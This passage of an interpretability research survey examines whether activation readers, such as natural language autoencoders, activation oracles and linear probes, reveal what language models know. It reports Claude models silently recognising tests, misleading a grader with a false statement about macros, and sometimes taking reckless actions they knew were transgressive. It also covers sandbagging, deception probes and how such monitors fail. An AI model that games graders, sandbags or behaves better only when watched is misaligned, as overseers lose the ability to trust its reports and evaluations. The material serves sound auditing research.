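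Models also fail to give right answers that nobody trained them to withhold. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measured knowledge with K, the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin. On about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, they found an average gap of 40% between K for a classifier reading activations and K for the models' own outputs. The classifier was trained on other facts of the same four types, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

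One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. In 1,000 attempts, Gemma 2 9B never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", so the researchers added it to the candidates. The table shows how the model and the classifier scored each answer.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Classifier reading activations |
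|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and K is the share of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. When answers are ranked by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The classifier ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. But it gives "Volvo" an 8% chance of being correct and "Volvo Buses" 46.5%, so a 50% threshold would reject both. A readout that ranks answers well may therefore still be unreliable for deciding whether a single answer is correct.

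Some of this knowledge is available without a readout. In every setting, the best output-based score was the probability the model assigned to "True" when researchers asked it whether an answer was correct. Llama did well on this score, which helps explain why its gap was only 14%. Like the censored Qwen models, these models were better at judging an answer than at giving it.

On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked a right answer first even though the model had never generated it. Some of these cases may be due to chance. If a model gives only four different wrong answers in 1,000 attempts and the right answer is added to them, a random score would rank the right answer first one time in five. Chance can't explain the average gap in K, because random scores would rank about half the pairs correctly regardless of the number of answers.

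The classifier can only choose from the answers it receives. On average, the three models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they picked the most likely token at each step. Choosing the answer the classifier ranked highest from 1,000 attempts raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers also added the right answer wherever it was missing, the figure rose to 32.0%, but that step requires already knowing the answer.

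### Reasoning and training as alternatives

Later studies got models to give some hard-to-reach answers without using activations. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with written reasoning switched on and off. Although most of the questions needed no step-by-step reasoning, switching it on raised the chance of at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

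Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Related facts in the reasoning also helped. When the researchers switched reasoning off and put those facts in the prompt, leaving out statements that gave away the answer, most of the gain from reasoning remained.

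Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but couldn't reliably recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts that the models didn't appear to have stored. This fits with reasoning mainly helping a model retrieve knowledge rather than work out the answer from other facts.

Training can also make answers easier to retrieve. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models for giving correct short answers and tested them on facts that were not in the training questions. Scores rose by an average of about 27% relative to their starting level. Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46% on one benchmark. The original models could usually produce the same facts within 256 attempts, so the training mostly made the models give first the answers they had previously given rarely. It fixed only 6–13% of failures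 in which 128 earlier attempts had produced no right answer.

These studies didn't use the models tested in *Inside-Out*, so they don't show how many of the answers those models never generated would appear with reasoning or training. But they suggest that an evaluator can treat a gap between a model's activations and its output as a sign that the model might do better with more effort.

### Traits that a model can't name

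A model may also infer something from a text but be unable to report it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of its activations at four to eight random positions in the text. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

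The researchers think this happens because these traits help a model predict the next word, but its chat training probably didn't teach it to report them. The NLA may also have made some of the inferences itself, since its verbalizer started as a copy of Qwen3-8B. The advantage may also be limited to weaker models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

After the first part of NLA training, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

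### Signs that Claude has recognised a test

Developers test how a model behaves in dangerous situations, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail the engineer over an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

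Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. They read the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript's responses and had a language model grade the descriptions. They flagged a transcript if at least one description referred to a test. The table combines figures from their paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

| Type of transcript | Share flagged |
|---|---|
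| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real use of Claude.ai | Under 1% |

The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those, Claude never mentioned a test. The two coding sessions it flagged were conversations about designing evaluations, so the errors were understandable.

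Because one description is enough to flag a transcript, small errors add up. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate of flags in real use suggests that errors were rarer than this, at least on ordinary conversations.

The method can also miss awareness that Claude states openly. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than Claude's own text did by mentioning a test. The method samples only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, and even descriptions from tokens next to the open mention didn't reflect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the percentages to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes it is in a test.

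### How Anthropic checked the readings

Because nobody can directly observe whether Claude takes a situation for a test, the researchers changed how likely it was to do so and checked whether the readings changed too. The comparison with real use was one check. In another, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The flagged share fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were within noise.

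They also edited the activations, using a direction computed from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. Adding the direction raised the flagged share in all six evaluations where they tried it, and subtracting it lowered the share. An NLA could pass this check by detecting the added direction itself. The evidence was stronger in three evaluations where subtracting the direction reduced both the flagged share and Claude's open mentions of a test.

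These checks don't fully separate a belief about being tested from recognition of a familiar type of text. The grader counted a description that mentioned the SWE-bench task format as a sign of awareness, but Claude might recognise that format without believing it was being tested. Making a prompt more realistic can't distinguish belief from recognition, because it would weaken both signals.

Other readings led to evidence that the researchers could check more directly. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model wrote any Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated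 replies.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much individual SAE features influence the output, supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

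### Reasoning about a grader

NLA explanations have also described Claude as reasoning about how its work would be graded. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used macros in a task that prohibited them, then added a variable to its script stating that it had used none. The NLA's explanation described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The false statement was visible in the script, but the motive appeared only in the explanation. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers found similar cases during Claude Opus 4.8's training, including some where neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

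Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of reading on a simpler task, asking Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random edit of the same kind did. The reading therefore captured something that influenced the model's choice, although the behaviour was fragile and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

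Finding the cause of a model's behaviour is harder than finding one suspicious thought. Anthropic had an AI auditor investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The auditor identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts when it had NLAs but not the model's training data, and in less than 3% when it had other interpretability tools.

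### Newer Claude models

Anthropic's later system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, suggest that unspoken awareness has persisted. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model showed significant rates of awareness of being tested and reasoning about being graded, and that these were "not always verbalized". Its interpretability analyses also indicated that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while aware that they were transgressive.

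The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, uses a different measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from Anthropic's automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these results from the card:

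| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 26% for SWE-bench Verified, because the transcripts and the standard for counting them differ. cheema also objects that the card gives little or no indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test could act more cautiously, or it could take a risk because it thinks nobody will be harmed, and these responses would have opposite implications for a safety assessment.

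Readouts may also be unreliable for identifying what influenced a choice. Bazzani and Mossing cite 2026 work in which NLAs and several other activation-based methods did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Showing that awareness influenced a choice requires a similar judgement about what the model would have done without it.

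A behavioural test can measure the effect more directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result probably applies to Mythos 5.2 too.

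peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task. It also measures the effect of telling a model about a test, whereas the readouts look for suspicions that the model formed by itself. If unspoken suspicion has a similar effect, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises could make it look much more honest than it is in real use.

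## Does the reader report the model's knowledge or its own?

A correct reading can come from the reader instead of the model's knowledge. Verbalizers are language models, so they can recover the input text from an activation and reason from it, or answer from facts they learned in training. Tests from 2026 suggest that this could explain many of their successes. Readers do sometimes recover information that isn't in the text, most clearly when researchers have planted a secret or injected a concept.

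### Three routes to the same answer

Suppose a model processes the sentence "She flew to Japan". An auditor asks a verbalizer which currency the traveller will need, and it answers "yen". The model may have computed "yen" while processing the sentence, and the verbalizer could then have read it from the activation. Or the activation may have contained only "Japan", and the verbalizer supplied the currency from its own knowledge. If the auditor's question mentioned Japan, the verbalizer could have answered without the activation.

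Text inversion, which means rebuilding the text from activations, is a privacy risk when the text belongs to someone else. An auditor usually has the transcript already and wants information beyond it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information "privileged" if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model.

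Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues mathematically that any information in a model's activations that isn't in the text comes from the model's weights, because the model computes its activations from the two. Someone who knew the weights and had unlimited computing power could therefore work out everything in the activations from the text. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target model has nearly the same weights, so the two will usually agree on general knowledge. A test of whose knowledge the verbalizer is reporting is more informative when the target has learned something that the verbalizer hasn't.

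### Matching the reader without activations

Li and colleagues examined Patchscopes, which needs no training, and the decoder trained on the LatentQA dataset. Earlier studies had tested both methods on simple facts, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the constellation that contains a star. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of each model, which saw the text but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six categories.

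| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA decoder | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The scoring favoured Patchscopes because the researchers inserted the activation at each of the reader's layers in turn and accepted the answer if it appeared in any of the outputs. On Llama, the decoder and the text-only model tied overall, but the decoder did better on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on foods' countries of origin (0.45 against 0.58).

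The decoder wasn't given the text, so it must have got the name of the country or athlete from the activations. But the test can't show whether the currency or sport came from there too, because a decoder with the same general knowledge as the model could infer them from the name.

To test whether text inversion could produce such scores, the researchers trained another copy of Llama to rebuild texts from activations, using 8.8 million passages unrelated to the test. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. This two-step method averaged 0.64, against 0.61 for the LatentQA decoder on activations from the same layer. With only one activation per text, the rebuilt texts were much less accurate, but the best version still averaged about 0.3, against 0.1 for Patchscopes under similar conditions. Verbalizers could therefore get these scores just by rebuilding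 the text, though this doesn't prove that they work that way.

### When the reader and the model know different things

Li and colleagues then gave the target model knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. They invented people, wrote biographies and interviews about them, and fine-tuned Llama on these texts. In one version, each person's attributes matched the social associations of their name. In another, they shuffled the attributes between people. In a third, they made up the attributes as well as the people. The table shows how often each method correctly gave a person's country of origin.

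| Attributes the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decoder's score of 0.72 is weaker evidence that it can read the target's knowledge than it looks. A reader can often guess a country from a name, and the text-only model lost marks for long replies because the researchers checked only the first 20 tokens. When the facts were shuffled so that names no longer helped in guessing them, the decoder's score fell to 0.03, even though the target had learned the shuffled facts. The decoder's answers about this target matched the typical attributes better than those the target had learned. With made-up attributes, both methods scored zero on all six questions about each person, including favourite food and sport.

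One objection is that the activations may not have contained the facts. Li and colleagues tested this with a larger set of invented people and at most ten possible answers per question. A linear probe got 18–38% right, depending on the attribute, while guessing among ten answers would get about 10%. The activations therefore seem to have contained some of the information, but the evidence is weak.

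After the researchers taught the LatentQA decoder the made-up facts, it averaged 0.24 when reading a target that had also learned them and 0.27 when reading one that hadn't. A decoder that reported only the target's knowledge should have failed in the second case, because that target hadn't been trained on the facts. The researchers ran the two tests separately, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the target's knowledge helped.

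These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and neither of the two methods they tested was an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Oracles have done better with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on Taboo models. These oracles had been trained only on the original model, so they couldn't have learned from training which secret word each Taboo model had.

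The reader could, however, have worked out the secret from clues. When Bersia and Gaintseva asked their Taboo models for hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 93% of the time. But the activations came from the models' replies, and a reader that recovers a reply about rings and Olympic medals can guess "gold". Bersia and Gaintseva got a more convincing result with prompts that made the models write uninformative text. The oracle still recovered the word well from models trained to cooperate with the game, so clues can't fully explain its success. It did less well on models trained to refuse questions about the secret.

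### Activation oracles on unfamiliar tasks

A 2026 trial tested oracles released for two Qwen3 models on safety-related tasks outside the oracles' training. A large part of the difficulty was getting a definite answer. When the researchers asked the oracles about the models' reasoning on 33 problems in mathematics, physics and logic, a language model judged 49% of 77 answers vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is working through a calculation" is hard to call wrong but gives an auditor very little information.

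One test checked whether the oracle used the model's activations or only the nearby words. The researchers wrote pairs of problems, one complete and the other missing necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then found neutral phrases that the model wrote in response to both, such as "That means we only need to". The words were identical, but the model's state should have differed because only one problem was solvable. The oracle gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 pairs. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

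Oracles also did poorly at explaining why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. About 10% of their answers were both correct and specific, and about 5% (roughly 100 of 2,300) remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. In a follow-up, they changed the mistake that led the model to reconsider but kept the words under study the same. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its explanation, it was repeating a keyword that appeared just before those words.

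The Qwen oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, so both learned the same facts about censored topics such as Falun Gong and Tiananmen Square. If the oracle reports that the model is withholding one of those facts, the auditor can't tell whether the oracle found it in the activations. On most prompts about these topics, an ordinary Qwen model given only the transcript did about as well as the oracle, and sometimes better.

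The oracle, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, sometimes revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations. Its training on varied questions, including ones about hidden instructions, seems to have weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen. An auditor could easily mistake its answers for a successful reading of the activations. The facts were true and Qwen had learned them, but the oracle revealed them because fine-tuning had changed its behavior.

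Some results suggest that the oracles did get information from the activations. They reconstructed the token before an activation better than a language model that saw only the decoded text (45% against 20% on a measure that combines precision and recall). On multiple-choice questions about why a model was changing course, they scored 66% against 47%, but there were only 15 questions, so the difference is three answers.

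The best evidence came from an edit that pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate. At low strength, the edited text was nearly identical to the original. The oracle detected the change and a text-only reader didn't, which text inversion can't explain. But this may be an easy case, because the edit adds one consistent direction to the activations, while a model's own uncertainty or intention might be spread across many. Most of the researchers' tests were small, but they remained optimistic about improving oracles.

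### Blind spots from training

Training a reader on a model can also make it worse at finding that model's secret. Bersia and Gaintseva expected an oracle trained on a particular Taboo model to specialize in reading it. In the clearest comparison, however, that oracle succeeded only 35% of the time, against 94% for an oracle trained on the original model and 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word.

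The drop from 94% to 71% shows that training on any of the altered models did some general harm. The further drop to 35% is the blind spot, which depended on the oracle's training rather than on the model under study. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and those trained on "moon" did the reverse.

One plausible cause is that the secret was present throughout the oracle's training, so it never helped distinguish one training example from another and the oracle could learn to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva didn't establish this, but they narrowed down where the failure occurs. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from its middle layers, especially layers 18 to 23, restored much of the secret word's probability. Without this repair, the oracle was often confident in a different word, so its confidence didn't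 reveal the error.

The effect was smaller in models trained to refuse, which were harder for every oracle to read. The study also used only one base model. Still, the result suggests that an auditor shouldn't rely on a reader trained specifically on the suspect model. A reader trained on an earlier version may be less well matched to the suspect model's activations, but it can't have learned to ignore the secret.

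### Do NLA descriptions explain an activation or only identify it?

An NLA learns to describe an activation so that a second model can rebuild it from the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this training rewards descriptions that identify the activation, whether or not they correctly explain what it does.

In their example, the first part of a description links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part calls it the model's decision to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to reconstruct the activation, the second can be false without lowering the reconstruction score. An auditor could replace the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

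Anthropic's experiments suggest that the words in a description can matter. When its researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used the difference to edit the model's activations, the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the edit, rather than the reconstruction score, showed what the activation did. On this view, an NLA supplies a hypothesis that an experiment has to test.

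Denamganaï proves that a high reconstruction score can't guarantee that the words in an NLA's descriptions have their usual meaning. Suppose an NLA swapped the words "gold" and "silver" in its descriptions, and its reconstructor reversed the swap before rebuilding the activation. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would get both metals wrong.

Training may not produce such an NLA, but Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that came close in one respect. They warm-started an NLA on implausible descriptions. After full training, it explained 68% of the variance in the activations, and a judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible. A standard NLA explained 70% of the variance, and 7.6% of its claims were judged plausible.

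### Telling a true account from a near miss

To measure how useful the descriptions are, Denamganaï had a language model write short, true accounts of real chatbot conversations. The model then wrote as many as eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". Various readers tried to rank the true account above the false ones, using a description, an activation or the transcript.

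Some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so each reader also did the task with evidence from the wrong conversation. This gives a floor, and the result is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence closes:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language model reading NLA descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B activations scored 0.615, against a floor of 0.563. Its gain was therefore 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. In the table, "identification" is the reader's score when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. Guessing would score about 0.5.

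| Reader and evidence (Qwen) | Identification | Gain against false versions | Gain after rewording the true account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 0.97 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, NLA description | 0.86 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe, activation | 0.86 | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| NLA's reconstructor, NLA description | 0.79 | 17.8% | 2.0% |

The descriptions usually contained enough to identify the conversation, but not to reject a false account of it. Rewording removed most of the advantage for the probe and the reconstructor, so they had probably relied on the wording of the true account rather than its claims. On Gemma-3-12B, the language model gained about 25% from NLA descriptions, 19% from an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% from the logit lens. The oracle might do better in normal use, since Denamganaï only asked it to describe the text and used a layer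 it wasn't trained on.

The transcript's near-perfect result is partly due to the test's design, because a model reading the transcript had already filtered out the false accounts it couldn't reject. The test also used one activation near the end of each conversation, which may not contain every detail. Even so, these claims were easy to check. An auditor has more reason to use a reader for facts about the model's processing that the transcript doesn't reveal.

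Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The models answered each question with and without the hint, which showed whether the hint had changed the answer or pointed to the one the model would have given anyway. Both kinds of transcript showed a hint naming an option and the model choosing it. On a set of general-knowledge questions, a linear probe distinguished the two cases with an AUC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. None of the 1,095 NLA descriptions mentioned the hint, and no reader of the descriptions gained more than 8%.

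Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Their NLAs stopped improving on the test early in training, and changes to the method didn't help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without a hint. Denamganaï's probes point to a different explanation, at least for the other two models, because the information was there just before the answer but the NLA didn't put it into words. Bazzani and Mossing read the activation at the hint, where less of that information may have been available.

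### False details and private codes

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in the descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected its score, but masking the content words made the score collapse. The reconstruction depended on the gist of the description rather than on any particular name or number.

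The 2% is a lower bound, because the method detected only 28% of topics that the activations were known to contain. The NLA is only part of the cause, since linear probes also recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist. Some of the details may never have been in the activation that the NLA described.

Dingeto found a more worrying failure in small models trained on artificial stories and market scenes, where the correct description was always known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false words that the reconstructor had learned to use as signals. One code took the place of a fact that the target hadn't yet processed. A separately trained reconstructor could use the true claims but not most of these signals.

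Private codes seem less important in released NLAs. Denamganaï gave Gemma's reconstructor descriptions from Qwen's NLA, and it distinguished true accounts from false ones about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor. In the reverse test, Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage only until the true account was reworded. Ordinary false details are a bigger concern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these stayed about as frequent throughout training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that false claims increased as reconstruction improved.

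That paper also identifies information that the usual training can't reward. The reconstructor must predict a single activation, and its best prediction is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose the description "a metal" fits four activations, each a single number: 0, 1, 1 and 2. A more precise description would separate 0 and 2 from the two 1s, but both groups average 1, so the extra detail wouldn't change the prediction or earn any reward, even though it would inform a reader. The paper proposes a variant, Flow-NLA, that predicts more than a single point.

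### Improvements to the readers

Anthropic recommends treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that descriptions are hardest to confirm where it matters most. A researcher can check a planned rhyme by changing it, but has no record of a released model's hidden objectives to check a description against. They propose separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains its role, and marking the explanation as unverified until an experiment supports it.

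Bazzani and Mossing tried to make the descriptions more accurate. Their improved NLA receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions. In a short final stage of training, a language model compares the descriptions with the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was lower sensitivity to injected concepts.

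Using this reward throughout training worked less well, because the NLA learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. One text described a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the version trained with the reward throughout mentioned only a probable university setting. The reward also doesn't cover claims about the model's inner state, since nobody can check them against the text. It therefore improves the claims an auditor could already verify, but that improvement doesn't show that the other claims have become more reliable.

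Giving an NLA more activations can also make it copy the text. One version received activations from 12 consecutive positions, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the source, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of text instead of a description explained 64% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 80% for this NLA. An NLA can therefore get much of a good reconstruction score by repeating the text.

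Other results are harder to explain this way. Bazzani and Mossing injected 58 concepts into Qwen3-8B's activations while it processed unrelated documents, and the NLA descriptions often mentioned the injected concept. The concept wasn't in the documents, so the NLA must have got it from the activations. The injected signal was strong, though, usually about as large as a typical activation.

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the reader. The developer chooses content in advance and trains the model to keep it readable by a linear probe. On a model with 160 million parameters, this raised the share of true words in a new verbalizer's descriptions from 6% to 44%. An independent probe could then rank true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The method can't help with content the developer didn't choose, and it shows what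 an activation stores rather than what the model uses.

### Controls for a sound claim

The easiest control is a text-only reader, a model with the same knowledge that sees the transcript and the question but no activations. If the activation reader has learned to give short answers, the text-only reader should have the same training, or it may score lower because of its style. A fine-tuned reader should also do the task without activations. In the Qwen trial, this test revealed that training had loosened the oracle's censorship. If either control does as well as the activation reader, the result isn't evidence of privileged information.

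If a secret was added by fine-tuning, researchers can also read the original model's activations on the same prompt, as Cywiński and colleagues did. Comparing the two shows whether the signal comes from fine-tuning, but it requires access to the original model and can't rule out that the signal is an artefact of narrow training.

Swapping activations tests whether the answer depends on the activation at all. Denamganaï kept the accounts the same and used evidence from a different conversation. Gong and colleagues built a similar check into Concept Lens by keeping the list of candidate phrases fixed and changing the activation to see whether the ranking changed. But a swap between different texts can't rule out text inversion, because the words change too. A stricter test keeps the words the same and changes only the model's state, as with the neutral phrases from complete and incomplete problems.

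Tests should also use facts that the reader can't know. These could be made-up biographies, a secret planted after the reader's training, or the result of running the model again without a hint. Li and colleagues also suggest events after the reader's training cutoff, or questions that the reader and the target answer differently. It is just as useful to test facts that the reader knows but the target never learned, which the reader shouldn't find in the target's activations.

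These controls guard against overestimating what a reader can extract from a model, but a reader can also miss information that is there. Before taking a reader's failure to find a secret as evidence that the model has none, an auditor should check that the same reader can find a similar secret in a model known to contain one.

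## Can activations show that a model is sandbagging?

Activations sometimes show signs of sandbagging, but in the main tests so far, probes haven't reliably separated sandbagging models from honest ones. In an auditing game that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in 2025, probes correctly identified one of two sandbaggers, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Training the models on a correct answer revealed more, though it also raised some honest models' scores. If sandbagging is rare, most of the models that even a good detector flags will be honest.

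### How role-play trains a deception probe

Researchers have few real examples of sandbagging to train probes on, so they start with dishonesty they can produce on demand. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They then write its reply themselves, using the same statement in both cases, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They repeat this with about 200 statements and train a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

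The probe leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. It reads activations at "The blue whale is the", before "largest" or "smallest" appears, so it can't learn to detect whether the statement is true. The reply's words up to that point are the same in both cases, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction.

The probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum s into a probability:

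probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. The researchers average over tokens to score a whole answer.

A model that works out the right answer to a test question and then gives a wrong one is behaving much like the deceptive character. If it represents the two situations similarly, a probe trained on statements about whales might also react to a deliberately failed chemistry exam. But this requires the model to represent its answer as false, and a model that has merely learned to produce weak answers may not do so. The probe may also miss underperformance that involves no false statement, such as losing at tic-tac-toe by choosing a bad square.

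### The first result and later corrections

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported that their role-play probes reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on test sets that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety tests. The probes also flagged some completely honest replies.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) later corrected one of the headline figures. The original probe had seemed to catch 96% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, while the probe classified each reply by its average token score. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from these averages instead, the probe caught 73%. The AUC results are unaffected because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

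The recipe also did much worse on Gemma 2 9B. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe had an AUC of 0.518 for sandbagging, barely above chance. Instructions about concealment raised the AUC to 0.657, but the researchers chose them after seeing the test results, so an auditor might not do as well. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained less than 3%.

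One reason may be that a probe learns a property that merely accompanies honesty in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran eight earlier probes on three tests that separated truth from such properties. In one test, the instructions asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the right answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so following the instructions meant giving a false answer. Another test made false answers more likely than true ones. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

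Training a model to sandbag makes wrong answers likely, so a probe that has learned to treat likely answers as honest could classify a sandbagging model as honest.

### The auditing game

AISI tested role-play probes in a contest with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. Taylor and colleagues describe how a red team built five models and a blue team tried to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests. The red team could give its models odd but harmless habits, as long as no honest model lost more than five percentage points on any test in the game. It couldn't train models directly against probes, but it could choose habits it expected to trigger the probes.

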